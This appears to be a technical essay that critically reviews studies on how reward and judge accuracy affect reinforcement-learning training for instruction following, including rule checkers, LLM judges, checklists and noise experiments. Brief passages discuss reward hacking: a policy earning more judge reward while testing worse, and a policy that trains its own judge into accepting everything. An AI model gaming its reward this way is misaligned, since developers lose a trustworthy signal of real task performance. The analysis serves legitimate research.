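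The test answers may also differ from the ones that matter in training. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts results better when the test answers come from the policy's starting model. With those answers, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, though the PPO difference was within the margin of error. The quality of the answers mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test paired a very good answer with a middling one, and best-of-N results best when it paired a middling answer with a poor one. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, until most of its answers are good and the reward has to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

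The prompts also affect how well accuracy predicts performance. When the researchers looked only at mathematics, accuracy correlated at 0.61 with the results of best-of-N sampling but only 0.15 with those of PPO. They suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during training. Similarly, a judge's accuracy on word limits might not predict how well a policy learns them from a mixture of constraints.

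Pairwise accuracy also ignores the gaps between scores, which affect how fast a policy learns, as Razin and colleagues showed in their experiment with a squeezed reward. *RewardBench 2* includes a small test of these gaps, with tasks such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

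Finally, accuracy leaves out the pattern of a reward's errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues work out what would happen if a reward were simply the true score plus independent noise, with both following a normal distribution. In that case accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. Their equations simplify to

$$\text{share of the measured gain that is real} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

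where $p$ is the pairwise accuracy. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in measured reward would be real, and at 90%, about nine tenths. Some of their reward models departed clearly from this curve. With one model as the truth, optimising harder against the imperfect rewards did almost no harm. With another, the true score eventually fell for nearly all of them, including rewards with similar accuracy to those in the first case. Their errors can't have been independent noise, and accuracy gave no warning of the difference.

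### What the correlations can show about cause

A strong correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance can help a developer choose a reward, even if accuracy doesn't cause the better performance. Larger judges, for example, tend to be more accurate and may also be harder to exploit. If only the second quality improves training, accuracy will still predict good results, but raising a small judge's accuracy on a benchmark won't necessarily improve the trained model.

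A weak or negative correlation doesn't rule out an effect. In the *RewardBench 2* training runs, the most accurate reward models also came from a different lineage than the model being trained, and the damage from that mismatch could have hidden a benefit from accuracy. The nine matched reward models avoid this problem, and their nearly identical results are better evidence that accuracy above a moderate level added little in those runs.

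Some comparisons within these studies are closer to experiments. Two of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* shared a base model, source of preferences, learning rate, and number of passes through the data, but one was trained on flipped labels. The policy trained with that model scored 38.0, while the policy trained with the other scored 59.5. This is good evidence that a grossly wrong reward makes the trained policy worse, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by improving a decent reward.

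Lai and colleagues also trained pairs of judges from the same model with the same data and settings. One judge in each pair was rewarded for any correct verdict, and the other only for correct verdicts backed by sound reasons. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the two judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 72.9% and 73.1%. The policy trained with the second judge had a higher overall average (59.7 against 57.6) but a lower score on IFBench (26.9 against 30.3), which tests performance on new constraints, the outcome that matters for the strong claim. With one reported policy per judge, either gap could be partly due to chance.

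## Training on checkable constraints alone: the main study

Zeng and colleagues make the fullest case for the strong claim in a study published in January 2026. They trained language models on hard constraints only, on soft constraints only, and on a mixture, and concluded that the accuracy of the reward matters more than the variety of the constraints. Hard-only training beat soft-only training but only matched mixed training, and in every comparison the runs differed in more than reward accuracy.

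### Three training sets from one source

The prompts come from VerInstruct, a set of 22,000 that Peng and colleagues built for their own experiments. Zeng and colleagues made a hard-only set and a soft-only set from it and used the original as the mixed set. Rule checkers scored the hard constraints, and the language model Qwen-3-32B judged the soft ones. An answer earned a reward only if it passed every check. Zeng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main experiments and repeated them with three other models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

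It is unclear what the hard-only set contained. Zeng and colleagues describe VerInstruct as 22.3% prompts with hard constraints and 77.7% prompts with soft ones, which would make the hard-only set about 4,900 prompts. But according to Peng and colleagues, those percentages are shares of the *constraints*, and a prompt has 6.2 constraints on average, or about 1.4 hard and 4.8 soft. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted a similar number of code-checkable constraints, 1.78 per prompt, from about 5,000 VerInstruct prompts.

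If hard constraints are spread fairly evenly across prompts, few prompts contain only hard constraints. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they separated hard constraints from soft ones. They may have deleted the soft constraints from the prompts, or left them in and not scored them. These are different experiments, because deleting them makes the prompts shorter and easier, while leaving them in gives the policy instructions that don't affect its reward.

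### Hard-only, soft-only and mixed training compared

The table shows each model's average score on five benchmarks, counting only requests that the model met in full.

| Starting model | Before training | Hard-only | Soft-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
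| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard-only training beat soft-only training with all four models, by 2.7, 2.3, 0.8 and 2.4 points. It scored higher than mixed training with two models and lower with the other two, always by less than 0.6 points. Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that hard-only models "consistently outperform" those trained on mixed data, but later in the paper they describe the two as "on par", which matches these results.

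An average over five benchmarks also favours hard-only training, because three of them (IFEval, Multi-IF and IFBench) test only hard constraints. The next table shows each benchmark separately, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Hard-only minus untrained | Hard-only minus soft-only | Hard-only minus mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +4.3 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Multi-IF | +6.8 | +4.4 | +0.7 |
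| IFBench | +2.6 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| CFBench | +3.8 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| FollowBench | +3.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Hard-only training's lead over soft-only training is largest on IFEval and Multi-IF, whose constraints most resemble the hard ones in training, and almost disappears on FollowBench. On CFBench, which covers the widest range of soft constraints, hard-only training tied with mixed training for two of the models and lost by 2 and 3 points for the others. Those losses are within the sampling error for a benchmark of that size, so they don't show that mixed training is better.

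In the first column, training on hard constraints raised scores on both benchmarks that include soft ones, by 3 to 4 points on average. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the skill carries over from hard constraints to soft ones. But the gains could come from the hard constraints alone, because CFBench and FollowBench contain those too and count a request as met only if the answer satisfies every constraint. Suppose a policy gets the tone right 80% of the time and the word limit right 60% of the time, independently. It meets both in 48% of its answers. If training raises the second figure to 80%, the policy meets both in 64%, although its tone hasn't improved. Scores broken down by constraint type would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the totals.

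Soft-only training also improved performance on constraints that a program can check, raising Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.5 to 77.8, about two thirds of the gain from hard-only training. Part of that gain may come from direct practice, since Peng and colleagues count format constraints as soft in their statistics and IFEval tests formatting. Still, the judge used in soft-only training was unreliable, so if transfer is a sign of a general skill, accurate rewards aren't the only way to produce that skill.

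### How reliable the rewards were

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap between hard-only and soft-only training to the judge. To measure the judge's reliability, they took 100 hard-constraint tasks from IFEval and 100 soft-constraint tasks from CFBench. Three experts labeled the answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The experts agreed closely on hard constraints (a kappa of 0.91) and fairly well on soft ones (0.78).

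| Reward | Hard: "precision" | Hard: recall of violations | Soft: "precision" | Soft: recall of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 96.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, whole list | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one at a time | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, whole list | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one at a time | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B, whole list | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
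| Qwen-3-32B, one at a time | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |

Qwen-3-32B, the judge used in training, caught only about a fifth of soft-constraint violations when it checked the whole list at once. J can't exceed the recall of violations, even if a judge accepts every compliant answer, so the judge's J on soft constraints was at most 0.21. The rule checker's J on hard constraints could be as high as 0.81. That is far better, but the checker still missed nearly a fifth of violations, so it isn't the "near-perfect ground truth" that Zeng and colleagues call it.

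Zeng and colleagues probably don't use "precision" in its strict sense, since they also call the 96.0 an agreement rate with human judgements, and the arithmetic supports that reading. If 96% of the answers accepted by the rule checker really complied, its recall of 81.2% would mean that at least 82% of all the answers complied. If Qwen-3-32B judged the same answers, its own two figures would then mean that it accepted at most half of the compliant ones and 69% of the violations, which is worse than chance. The figures are consistent if they measure overall agreement. In that case, Qwen-3-32B accepted at most nearly 90% of the compliant answers, so its J on hard constraints was no more than about 0.2.

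The sample was also small. If each task supplied one answer, perhaps 20 of the 100 hard-constraint answers contained violations, so the recall of 30.6% could plausibly be 20 points higher or lower. The ranking of the rewards is clear enough, but the exact gaps between them are uncertain.

In training, the judge may have been even less reliable than in this test. Zeng and colleagues found that its precision on soft constraints fell by 2.5% and its recall by 5.6% when an instruction had two constraints instead of one. VerInstruct prompts have several times as many constraints.

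The training curves are a second piece of evidence against the judge. The soft-only policy earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only policy but scored about 2% lower on the tests. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. But a judge that misses four out of five violations would give high rewards from the first step, whether or not the policy had learned to exploit it. A gap between the judge's verdicts and the experts' that widened during training would be evidence of hacking, but the experts labelled only answers from the untrained model.

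The same judge's recall on soft constraints rose from 20.9% to 54.7% when it checked one constraint at a time. Zeng and colleagues do not report training one policy with each version of the judge on the same soft-only prompts. That comparison would have changed the accuracy of the reward and very little else.

### Adding false positives on purpose

They did run one experiment that manipulates accuracy directly. During hard-only training, they set the reward to 1 with probability $p$, whatever the rule checker had decided. If $a$ and $b$ are the checker's acceptance rates for compliant and violating answers, the new rates are

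$$a' = a + p\,(1-a), \qquad b' = b + p\,(1-b)$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$J' = a' - b' = (1-p)\,J$$

Forcing half of the rewards to 1 therefore halves both J and the recall of violations, so the experiment simulates a judge that accepts too many violations. This is the best causal evidence in the study because the prompts, the constraints and the policy all stay the same.

With $p$ at 10% or less, noise did not reduce performance, and the IFEval score rose slightly. Above that, performance fell as the noise increased. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a little noise usually leaves the ranking of answers within a group intact and may also increase the policy's exploration.

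The first explanation is sound but incomplete. If the checker is right, a compliant answer already has a reward of 1, so forcing rewards up can create ties but can't put a failing answer ahead of a compliant one. In a group with four failing answers and $p$ at 10%, all four keep their reward of 0 about two thirds of the time.

The theory of random errors explains this more simply, without invoking exploration. If 70% of answers comply, forcing a share $p$ = 10% of the rewards to 1 leaves the average update at about 93% of its normal size, a difference too small to show up in a single run per setting. Even at $p$ = 50%, the update is still about 64% of its normal size. With a fixed number of training steps, the theory predicts hardly any effect at small $p$ and a gradual decline as $p$ grows, which is roughly what Zeng and colleagues observed.

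This supports the weak claim. At least above 10% noise, a less accurate reward for hard constraints produced a policy that followed them less well. It is unclear whether the policy would have caught up with longer training.

### From random noise to a real judge

Zeng and colleagues used the noise experiment to argue that accuracy explains the whole gap between hard-only and soft-only training. They converted the judge's errors into an equivalent noise level, based on how far its recall of violations fell short of the rule checker's. Then they compared the soft-only and mixed models with a hard-only model trained at that level. The IFEval scores differed by less than 0.5 points, for example at $p$ = 50%. They concluded that performance depends on reward precision rather than diversity.

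The conversion is doubtful. The 50% is close to the difference between the rule checker's recall on hard constraints and the judge's (81.2 − 30.6 = 50.6), but forcing rewards multiplies recall by $1-p$. Lowering recall from 81.2% to 30.6% therefore takes a $p$ of 62%, and matching the judge's recall on soft constraints, which are what it scored in training, takes 74%. Since performance declines with noise, a hard-only model at the correct noise level would probably have scored lower on IFEval than the soft-only model did. The equality at 50% would then be a coincidence, and accuracy would not fully explain the soft-only model's performance.

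The comparison also treats the judge's errors as random, although they probably follow patterns that a policy can learn. In the experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter verifier did much more harm than randomly flipping group verdicts. The policy's best reward stalled at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier.

CFBench is the more important test of the strong claim because the hard-only model was never rewarded for most of what CFBench measures. The paper contradicts itself about the result. Zeng and colleagues report that the hard-only model "significantly outperforms" the soft-only and mixed models on CFBench, but in the next sentence they conclude that hard-only training with imprecise rewards fails to generalise. In the caption to the accompanying graph, they attribute the failure to "low reward noise", which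 would mean that fairly accurate rewards don't generalise either.

The main results help clarify the intended meaning. Without added noise, the hard-only version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 49 on CFBench, against 51 for the mixed version and 47 for the soft-only one. Noise is unlikely to have lifted the hard-only model clearly above 51. The most coherent reading is that "outperforms" should be "underperforms" and "low reward noise" should be "low reward precision". If so, the hard-only model did worse than the other two on CFBench when all three had similarly noisy rewards, which means that what the policy trained on did matter. That would count against the paper's main conclusion. Because the text and caption conflict, though, the CFBench result is weak evidence for any position.

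### More constraints per prompt

To test diversity, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of constraints per prompt in both hard-only and soft-only training. Scores rose noticeably when they used a quarter of the constraints, then fell slightly as they added more. They concluded that diversity brings little benefit beyond a low threshold.

However, the number of constraints in a prompt is a poor measure of diversity. A prompt with four different word and keyword requirements is more demanding than a prompt with one, but hardly more varied. Peng and colleagues count only two broad categories of hard constraints in VerInstruct, length and keywords, so adding more constraints in the hard-only runs could add little variety. When Pyatkin and colleagues varied the types of constraint, they found that more variety helped models follow new constraints.

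Adding constraints also makes an all-or-nothing reward harder to earn, and in the soft-only runs the judge becomes less accurate as the list grows. These two effects could be offsetting a benefit from diversity, leaving the curve flat.

### A method built on the finding

Zeng and colleagues turned their conclusion into a training method, high-precision proxy training (HPPT), which changes the data in two steps.

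1. They train a policy on all the prompts in a pilot run, for example for five passes through the data, and keep only those prompts for which at least one answer earned a reward.
2. They limit each remaining prompt to at most one soft constraint, so that the judge has less to check.

The table shows what each step added for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench | Average |
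|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 51.1 | 28.9 | 44 | 61.4 | 51.6 |
| Hard-only | 80.8 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 49 | 69.0 | 57.9 |
| Mixed | 78.4 | 58.3 | 29.6 | 51 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| First step only | 85.0 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 54 | 70.8 | 62.7 |
| Both steps (HPPT) | 87.3 | 68.7 | 40.1 | 57 | 70.9 | 64.8 |

The gains are large and appear on all five benchmarks. In their table, Zeng and colleagues report that HPPT beat the untrained model by 13.2 points. In the abstract, they give this gain as 13.4% and describe it as an improvement over "competitive baselines". The fairer comparison is with ordinary mixed training, which HPPT beat by 7.5 points, or 5.5 points with Qwen2.5-32B.

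HPPT also beat hard-only training by 6.9 points while keeping some soft constraints in the data. This is evidence that removing the judge is not the best way to improve a policy.

Most of the benefit came from the first step, dropping the prompts that never earned a reward. This accounts for 11.2 of the 13.2 points gained over the untrained model and 5.5 of the 7.5 gained over mixed training. That is twice the gap between hard-only and soft-only training, so it matters a good deal whether this step made the reward more precise.

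### Does the filter make the reward more precise?

Under the strict definition, the filter can't change precision, because precision depends only on the accepted answers and the filter removes only prompts on which the reward accepted nothing. Suppose there are ten prompts with eight answers each. On three prompts, the reward correctly rejects all 24 answers. On the other seven, it accepts 40 answers, of which 30 comply, and correctly rejects the other 16. Precision is 75% both before and after filtering, but the recall of violations falls from 80% to 62% because the filter removes the 24 correct rejections. A prompt that nobody could satisfy stays in the data if the judge accepted even one bad answer to it.

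Zeng and colleagues describe the removed prompts as noise caused by constraints that are practically impossible to satisfy. Some may have had faulty checkers that rejected good answers, and removing those prompts would raise J. But if the constraints were impossible or too difficult, the checkers correctly rejected every answer.

Another possible explanation is that the filter removes prompts from which the policy learns nothing because all eight answers get the same reward. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups of answers are common even with a perfect verifier, and that the training method DAPO leaves them out for this reason. Removing these prompts would leave each batch with more prompts the policy can learn from, regardless of how accurate the reward is.

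That probably isn't the full explanation either. In the training curves for Qwen2.5-32B, the average reward lay between roughly 0.70 and 0.875. With rewards of 0 or 1, an average of 0.70 means that at most 30% of the prompts can have had no passing answer. Removing those prompts would give each batch at most 1.4 times as many useful ones. Mixed training gained only 3.1 points over the untrained 32B model, so up to 40% more useful prompts seem unlikely to add another 5.5. The second step must have contributed something, and the filter also makes the remaining prompts easier on average. Zeng and colleagues tested the two steps separately only with the 7B model, for which they show no such curves.

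A control run could largely show where the gain came from. It would use the mixed data but, as DAPO does, replace any prompt whose responses all received the same reward. If this run matched the filtered one, the gain would have come from better use of each batch. If it fell short, faulty checks or difficulty would be more likely causes, and an expert could read a sample of the discarded prompts to see which.

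The second step is more likely to have improved accuracy, because the judge was more reliable with fewer constraints. It added 2.1 points, but it also made the prompts easier and changed the balance between hard and soft constraints.

The efficiency figures also need correcting, because they leave out the pilot run. Zeng and colleagues report that HPPT reduces training time by 58%, because a step with the 32B model took 8.2 minutes instead of the 19.6 minutes for mixed training. If a batch holds 128 prompts, five passes through 22,000 prompts take about 860 steps, more than the 600 steps in the published training settings. Unless the pilot is much shorter than their example, HPPT takes longer overall than mixed training. Plain hard-only training does save time, at 6.5 minutes per step, and it matched mixed training on average. For a developer, this may be the study's most useful result.

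### Other methods and other abilities

Zeng and colleagues compare HPPT with three other methods for training Qwen models of similar size. One of these, IF-RLVR by Pyatkin and colleagues, uses only hard constraints but many more types of them. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 87.3 and 40.1 for HPPT. The IF-RLVR version that started from the same instruction-tuned model as HPPT scored 89.1 and 45.9. The method with more varied training data therefore did clearly better on new hard constraints. Both methods rely heavily on rule checkers, so a difference in reward accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap.

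Zeng and colleagues also list the wrong FollowBench score for the method from *Instructions are all you need*, though the error doesn't change the ranking. The 63.8 they list belongs to a different, stronger model, and the Qwen2.5-7B version scored 57.5. The untrained model's score also differs between the two papers, at 61.4 in Zeng and colleagues' paper and 55.1 in *Instructions are all you need*, so the gains are easier to compare than the scores. HPPT added 9.5 points and the other method added 2.4.

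The study also tests unrelated skills. HPPT barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics (GSM8K), which went from 92.1 to 92.3, but lowered its score on general knowledge (MMLU) from 74.5 to 73.1. The 32B model improved slightly on both. Zeng and colleagues say that IF-RLVR, by contrast, reduced accuracy in mathematics by 76.8 points, to 15.3.

That contrast is misleading. The 15.3 comes from an IF-RLVR model trained from a base model that had never been taught to answer questions in a conversation, which Pyatkin and colleagues give as the reason for its low scores. The 92.1 comes from the instruction-tuned model. When Pyatkin and colleagues started from a model that had already been through such training, its mathematics score fell from 84.3 to 83.2. There is also no evidence that accurate rewards protected the HPPT models' other skills, because the paper reports no general-ability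 results for the soft-only or mixed models.

### The attention analysis

Zeng and colleagues examined the models' attention weights to find out why training on word counts would improve anything else. These weights determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. They divided each prompt into the system prompt, the user's query and the constraints, and calculated the average weight on each part.

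On IFEval, hard-only training increased the weight on the query by 0.38 and reduced the weight on the constraints by 0.46. Soft-only training did the reverse, reducing the weight on the query by 0.40 and increasing the weight on the constraints by 0.36. The trends on CFBench were similar. In one example prompt, which asked for a funny riddle of 600 to 700 words, the hard-only model attended less to the two numbers than the untrained and soft-only models did. Zeng and colleagues infer that the hard-only model had internalised instruction following, so it relied less on looking at the constraints and could give more attention to the query.

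The measurements are consistent with that explanation, but also with more mundane ones. A model that pays less attention to the constraints might be neglecting them more often, and only the test scores are evidence against this. The type of constraint could also matter. A writer can read a word limit once and keep count, but tone affects every sentence, so training on tone might increase attention to the constraints regardless of the judge's accuracy.

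The noise experiment could test whether reward accuracy or constraint type produces the attention pattern. If accuracy does, a hard-only model trained with half its rewards forced to 1 should look more like the soft-only model. If constraint type does, the noise should make little difference. A stronger test would intervene on the attention itself, for example by restoring the original attention to the constraints and checking whether performance on soft constraints drops.

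Zeng and colleagues are more cautious about this in their limitations section. They call the attention analysis a qualitative proxy and say they have no quantitative measure of the "meta-skill". They also note that it may be impossible to write a checker for complex or abstract requests, so developers will still need judges. In an appendix, they add that diversity helps as long as the reward is precise, which is a more moderate position than the paper's title suggests.

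### What changed along with accuracy

Hard-only training differs from soft-only training in the types of constraint the policy is trained on, the amount of data, and the source of the rewards, which is a program instead of a language model. The number of constraints per prompt may also differ, depending on how the researchers split the prompts. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 2 or 3 points.

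The amount of data probably matters least. When Peng and colleagues trained on VerInstruct, they typically found the best checkpoint within 200 steps of 32 prompts each, or 6,400 prompts at most. A hard-only set of about 4,900 prompts isn't much smaller.

Constraint type is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the hard-only model's lead is largest on the benchmarks that resemble its training. The noise experiment holds constraint type constant, but its clearest result is on IFEval, which doesn't test the strong claim.

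Zeng and colleagues also report a single result for each setting and no variation between random seeds. Each 7B run took up to 24 hours on 64 processors, so repeating them all would have taken a lot of computing time. The four starting models provide some replication. Hard-only training beat soft-only training in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in one, which is unlikely to be luck. It beat mixed training in 11, lost in 7 and tied in 2. The sizes of individual gaps are less dependable. For example, about 70% of the 2.4-point lead on Llama comes from one gap of 8.3 points on Multi-IF.

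An earlier experiment on the same prompts had suggested the opposite. Peng and colleagues started with a version of Tulu 3 8B that scored 68.4 on IFEval and 63 on CFBench. Training it with rewards for hard constraints alone raised its IFEval score to 74.7 but lowered its CFBench score to 59. Training it with rewards for soft constraints alone, which came from a judge model, raised the scores to 76.2 on IFEval and 73 on CFBench, so the judge's rewards produced the better policy even on hard constraints. The judge, QwQ-32B, was somewhat more reliable than Qwen-3-32B in tests by Zeng and colleagues, but it still caught only a third of the violations of soft constraints when it read the whole list of constraints.

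## Changing the verifier and keeping the rest fixed

Zeng and colleagues changed the constraints along with the reward, so their results can't separate the two effects. Dash and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, kept the starting model, the prompts and the training algorithm the same and changed only how they scored the answers. Their experiment is the closest thing to a causal test of reward accuracy in instruction following, although it mostly tests the weak claim.

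### One model, one set of prompts, several judges

The starting policy was Command R7B, a small Cohere model with some extra training in mathematics and code. Each of the 56,339 training prompts included one or more of IFEval's 25 types of hard constraint. A program can check all 25 types, so the researchers could compare language-model judges with a nearly exact reward on the same prompts.

Before training, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight yes-or-no questions. During training, a judge answered each question in a separate call, and the reward was the share of yes answers. The researchers then swapped the judge, the checklists or both. The table shows the policy's IFEval score after 200 steps of GRPO.

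| Source of the checklists | Starting policy as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True constraints | – | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The policy scored 73.9 before training and 87.2 after training with the rule checker.

With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the policy did not improve when the judge was a frozen copy of itself, but it gained 8.5 points with the 20-billion-parameter judge and 10.1 with the 120-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence for the weak claim, but it doesn't show whether the policy follows new kinds of constraint better, because IFEval tests the same 25 types that the policy trained on.

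The gap between the two larger judges is less certain. A score near 84% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Dash and colleagues report only the best run from a range of learning rates. However, the larger judge did better with all three kinds of checklist.

### Wrong questions cost more than wrong verdicts

The same table shows how much of the remaining loss came from the judge. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the 120B judge, the policy scored 3.2 points lower than the one trained with the rule checker. Replacing the checklists with the true constraints recovered 2.6 of those points, leaving 0.6 for the judge's wrong verdicts. With the 20B judge, the gap was 4.8 points, of which 3.5 came from the checklists and 1.3 from the verdicts.

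A better judge also helped more when the checklists were worse. The 120B judge's lead over the 20B judge was 5.9 points with the starting policy's own checklists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true constraints. Dash and colleagues describe typical faults in the checklists, such as combining two requirements in one question, leaving out a constraint, or adding a requirement the user never made, such as that the response be engaging. A stronger judge can't restore a missing constraint, but it may interpret a clumsy question more sensibly because it has the user's request as well as the checklist.

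Longer training halved the gap between the policies trained with the two judges but did not narrow their gap to the one trained with the rule checker. By step 500, the scores were 84.2 with the 20B judge, 85.0 with the 120B judge and 88.9 with the rule checker. The theory of random errors predicts that the gap between the judges will shrink if the noisier judge mainly slows training. Faulty checklists would explain the remaining gap of about 4 to 5 points to the rule checker, since more training would not correct a policy that had learned to satisfy a slightly wrong list.

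### Bias and variance in a checklist

Dash and colleagues also compared checklists with a single verdict on the whole answer. Their theoretical argument weighs two effects against each other.

Averaging several verdicts makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on $K$ questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to $1/4$ for a single verdict. With six questions, the limit is about 0.04.

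Partial credit, on the other hand, biases the reward, because an answer that breaks one requirement out of six still earns most of it.

The theorem gives conditions under which the checklist produces a more accurate update than the single verdict. The measure of accuracy is the average squared distance from the update that a perfect all-or-nothing reward would produce. For an answer that meets every requirement, the judge must accept individual met requirements at least as often as it accepts whole correct answers. For an answer that fails, the condition is

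$$m^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le b$$

where $m$ is the average checklist reward for that answer and $b$ is the rate at which the single verdict accepts failing answers. Adding questions shrinks the second term but doesn't lower $m$, so a long checklist can't make up for too much partial credit.

This condition is hard to meet. As a single-verdict judge, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 29% of failing answers. At that rate, a six-question checklist meets the condition only if $m$ is at most 0.50. Given the judge's measured error rates, a failing answer stays within that limit only if it meets at most two of the six requirements. An answer that breaks only one requirement scores about 0.77 on average, and for such answers the checklist's update is less accurate than the single verdict's.

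Dash and colleagues report that a related condition, which involves only the bias, held for 81.5% of the starting policy's answers. Most of these answers were probably correct, and with these judges the condition automatically holds for correct answers. If 74% of all the answers were correct, as the policy's IFEval score suggests, the condition held for fewer than a third of the failing ones.

Squared error is also only a rough measure of how a judge's errors affect GRPO training. It counts the judge's general leniency as an error, but GRPO removes that leniency when it subtracts the group's average. The training results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

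### When a lower J trains an equally good policy

The researchers measured each judge's error rates on the starting policy's answers, using the rule checker's verdicts as the reference.

| Judge and method | Accepts compliant | Accepts violating | J | IFEval at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, single verdict | 47.7% | 33.8% | 0.139 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 87.3% | 28.3% | 0.590 | 84.2 |
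| GPT-OSS-120B, single verdict | 55.2% | 29.1% | 0.261 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 86.0% | 28.8% | 0.572 | 85.0 |

The error rates are for whole answers in the single-verdict rows and for individual constraints in the checklist rows.

In these results, a higher J did not always go with a better policy. With checklists, the 120B judge had a slightly lower J than the 20B judge but trained a slightly better policy. The 120B judge's single verdicts had a J of only 0.261 but trained a policy about as good as the one trained with its checklists, which had a J of 0.572. Even the 20B judge's single verdicts, with a J of 0.139, raised the IFEval score by 6.9 points.

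The two checklist values of J are too close to rank the judges. If the measurement used one answer for each IFEval prompt, it included roughly 140 failing answers, which would give each J a standard error of about 0.04. Dash and colleagues also measured J on the true constraints, not on DeepSeek-R1's questions. When they trained with the true constraints as checklists, the two judges produced nearly equal policies, as expected from their nearly equal values of J. The larger judge's clearest leads came with questions on which nobody had measured J.

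The comparison between single verdicts and checklists is misleading for another reason. One J describes a verdict on a whole answer and the other a verdict on one constraint, but the policy receives the average of several such verdicts. Suppose one answer meets all $n$ requirements and another breaks exactly one. If the errors are independent, the gap between their average rewards, divided by the typical noise in those rewards, is

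$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{\left(n-\tfrac12\right)a(1-a) + \tfrac12\, b(1-b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the judge's acceptance rates for met and violated requirements. A single verdict is the case $n=1$. For the 120B judge, the ratio is 0.71 with five questions and 0.57 with eight, against 0.55 for its single verdict, so the checklist has little advantage. For the 20B judge, it is 0.76 and 0.61 against 0.29. That matches the training results, in which checklists helped the smaller judge by 3.4 points and the larger one not at all. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that error rates measured on true constraints also apply to DeepSeek-R1's questions.

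Some of the apparent errors in the single verdicts may not be errors. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. An answer that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the rule checks, but a judge might reject it because these are political fiction. That rejection would count as a false negative against the rule checker and lower J, even though the judge would be checking the genre, which the rules don't cover.

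### The exact checker gained least in mathematics

The training data contained no mathematics, so the researchers used three mathematics benchmarks to test whether other skills changed. These are the scores at step 500.

| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 | 28.7 |
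| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 | 28.5 |
| Rule checker | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 | 28.0 |

The rule checker trained the best policy on IFEval but produced the smallest gain on all three mathematics benchmarks. If accuracy alone determined how far the benefits spread, it should have produced the largest. But the differences are small. MATH500 has 500 problems and a standard error of about 1.4 points, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. The results don't support the strong claim for unrelated skills, but they don't show that an exact reward is harmful either.

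The rewards also differed in coverage. The prompt for writing the checklists specified questions that would establish whether an answer was completely correct, so the checklists could cover the substance of the request as well as its constraints. Dash and colleagues suggest another explanation, that partial credit is a more informative signal. Training with single verdicts from the 120B judge, which also cover the whole request, led to a score of 88.0 on MATH500, compared with 90.2 for the checklist. Coverage alone would not explain that difference, though it too could be due to chance.

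The training method affected math performance more than the verifier did. When the researchers trained the policy to imitate answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 81.9 on IFEval, but its MATH500 score fell 4 points to 83.6.

### A policy that judges itself

A frozen copy of the starting policy was useless as a judge, and training the judge along with the policy was worse. In another experiment, Dash and colleagues used one set of parameters for both writing and judging, and the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps.

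The policy can raise its reward against a separate judge only by writing answers that the judge would already accept. If the policy and the judge share parameters, an update can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. The judge then drifts towards answering yes to everything, at which point its J is 0.

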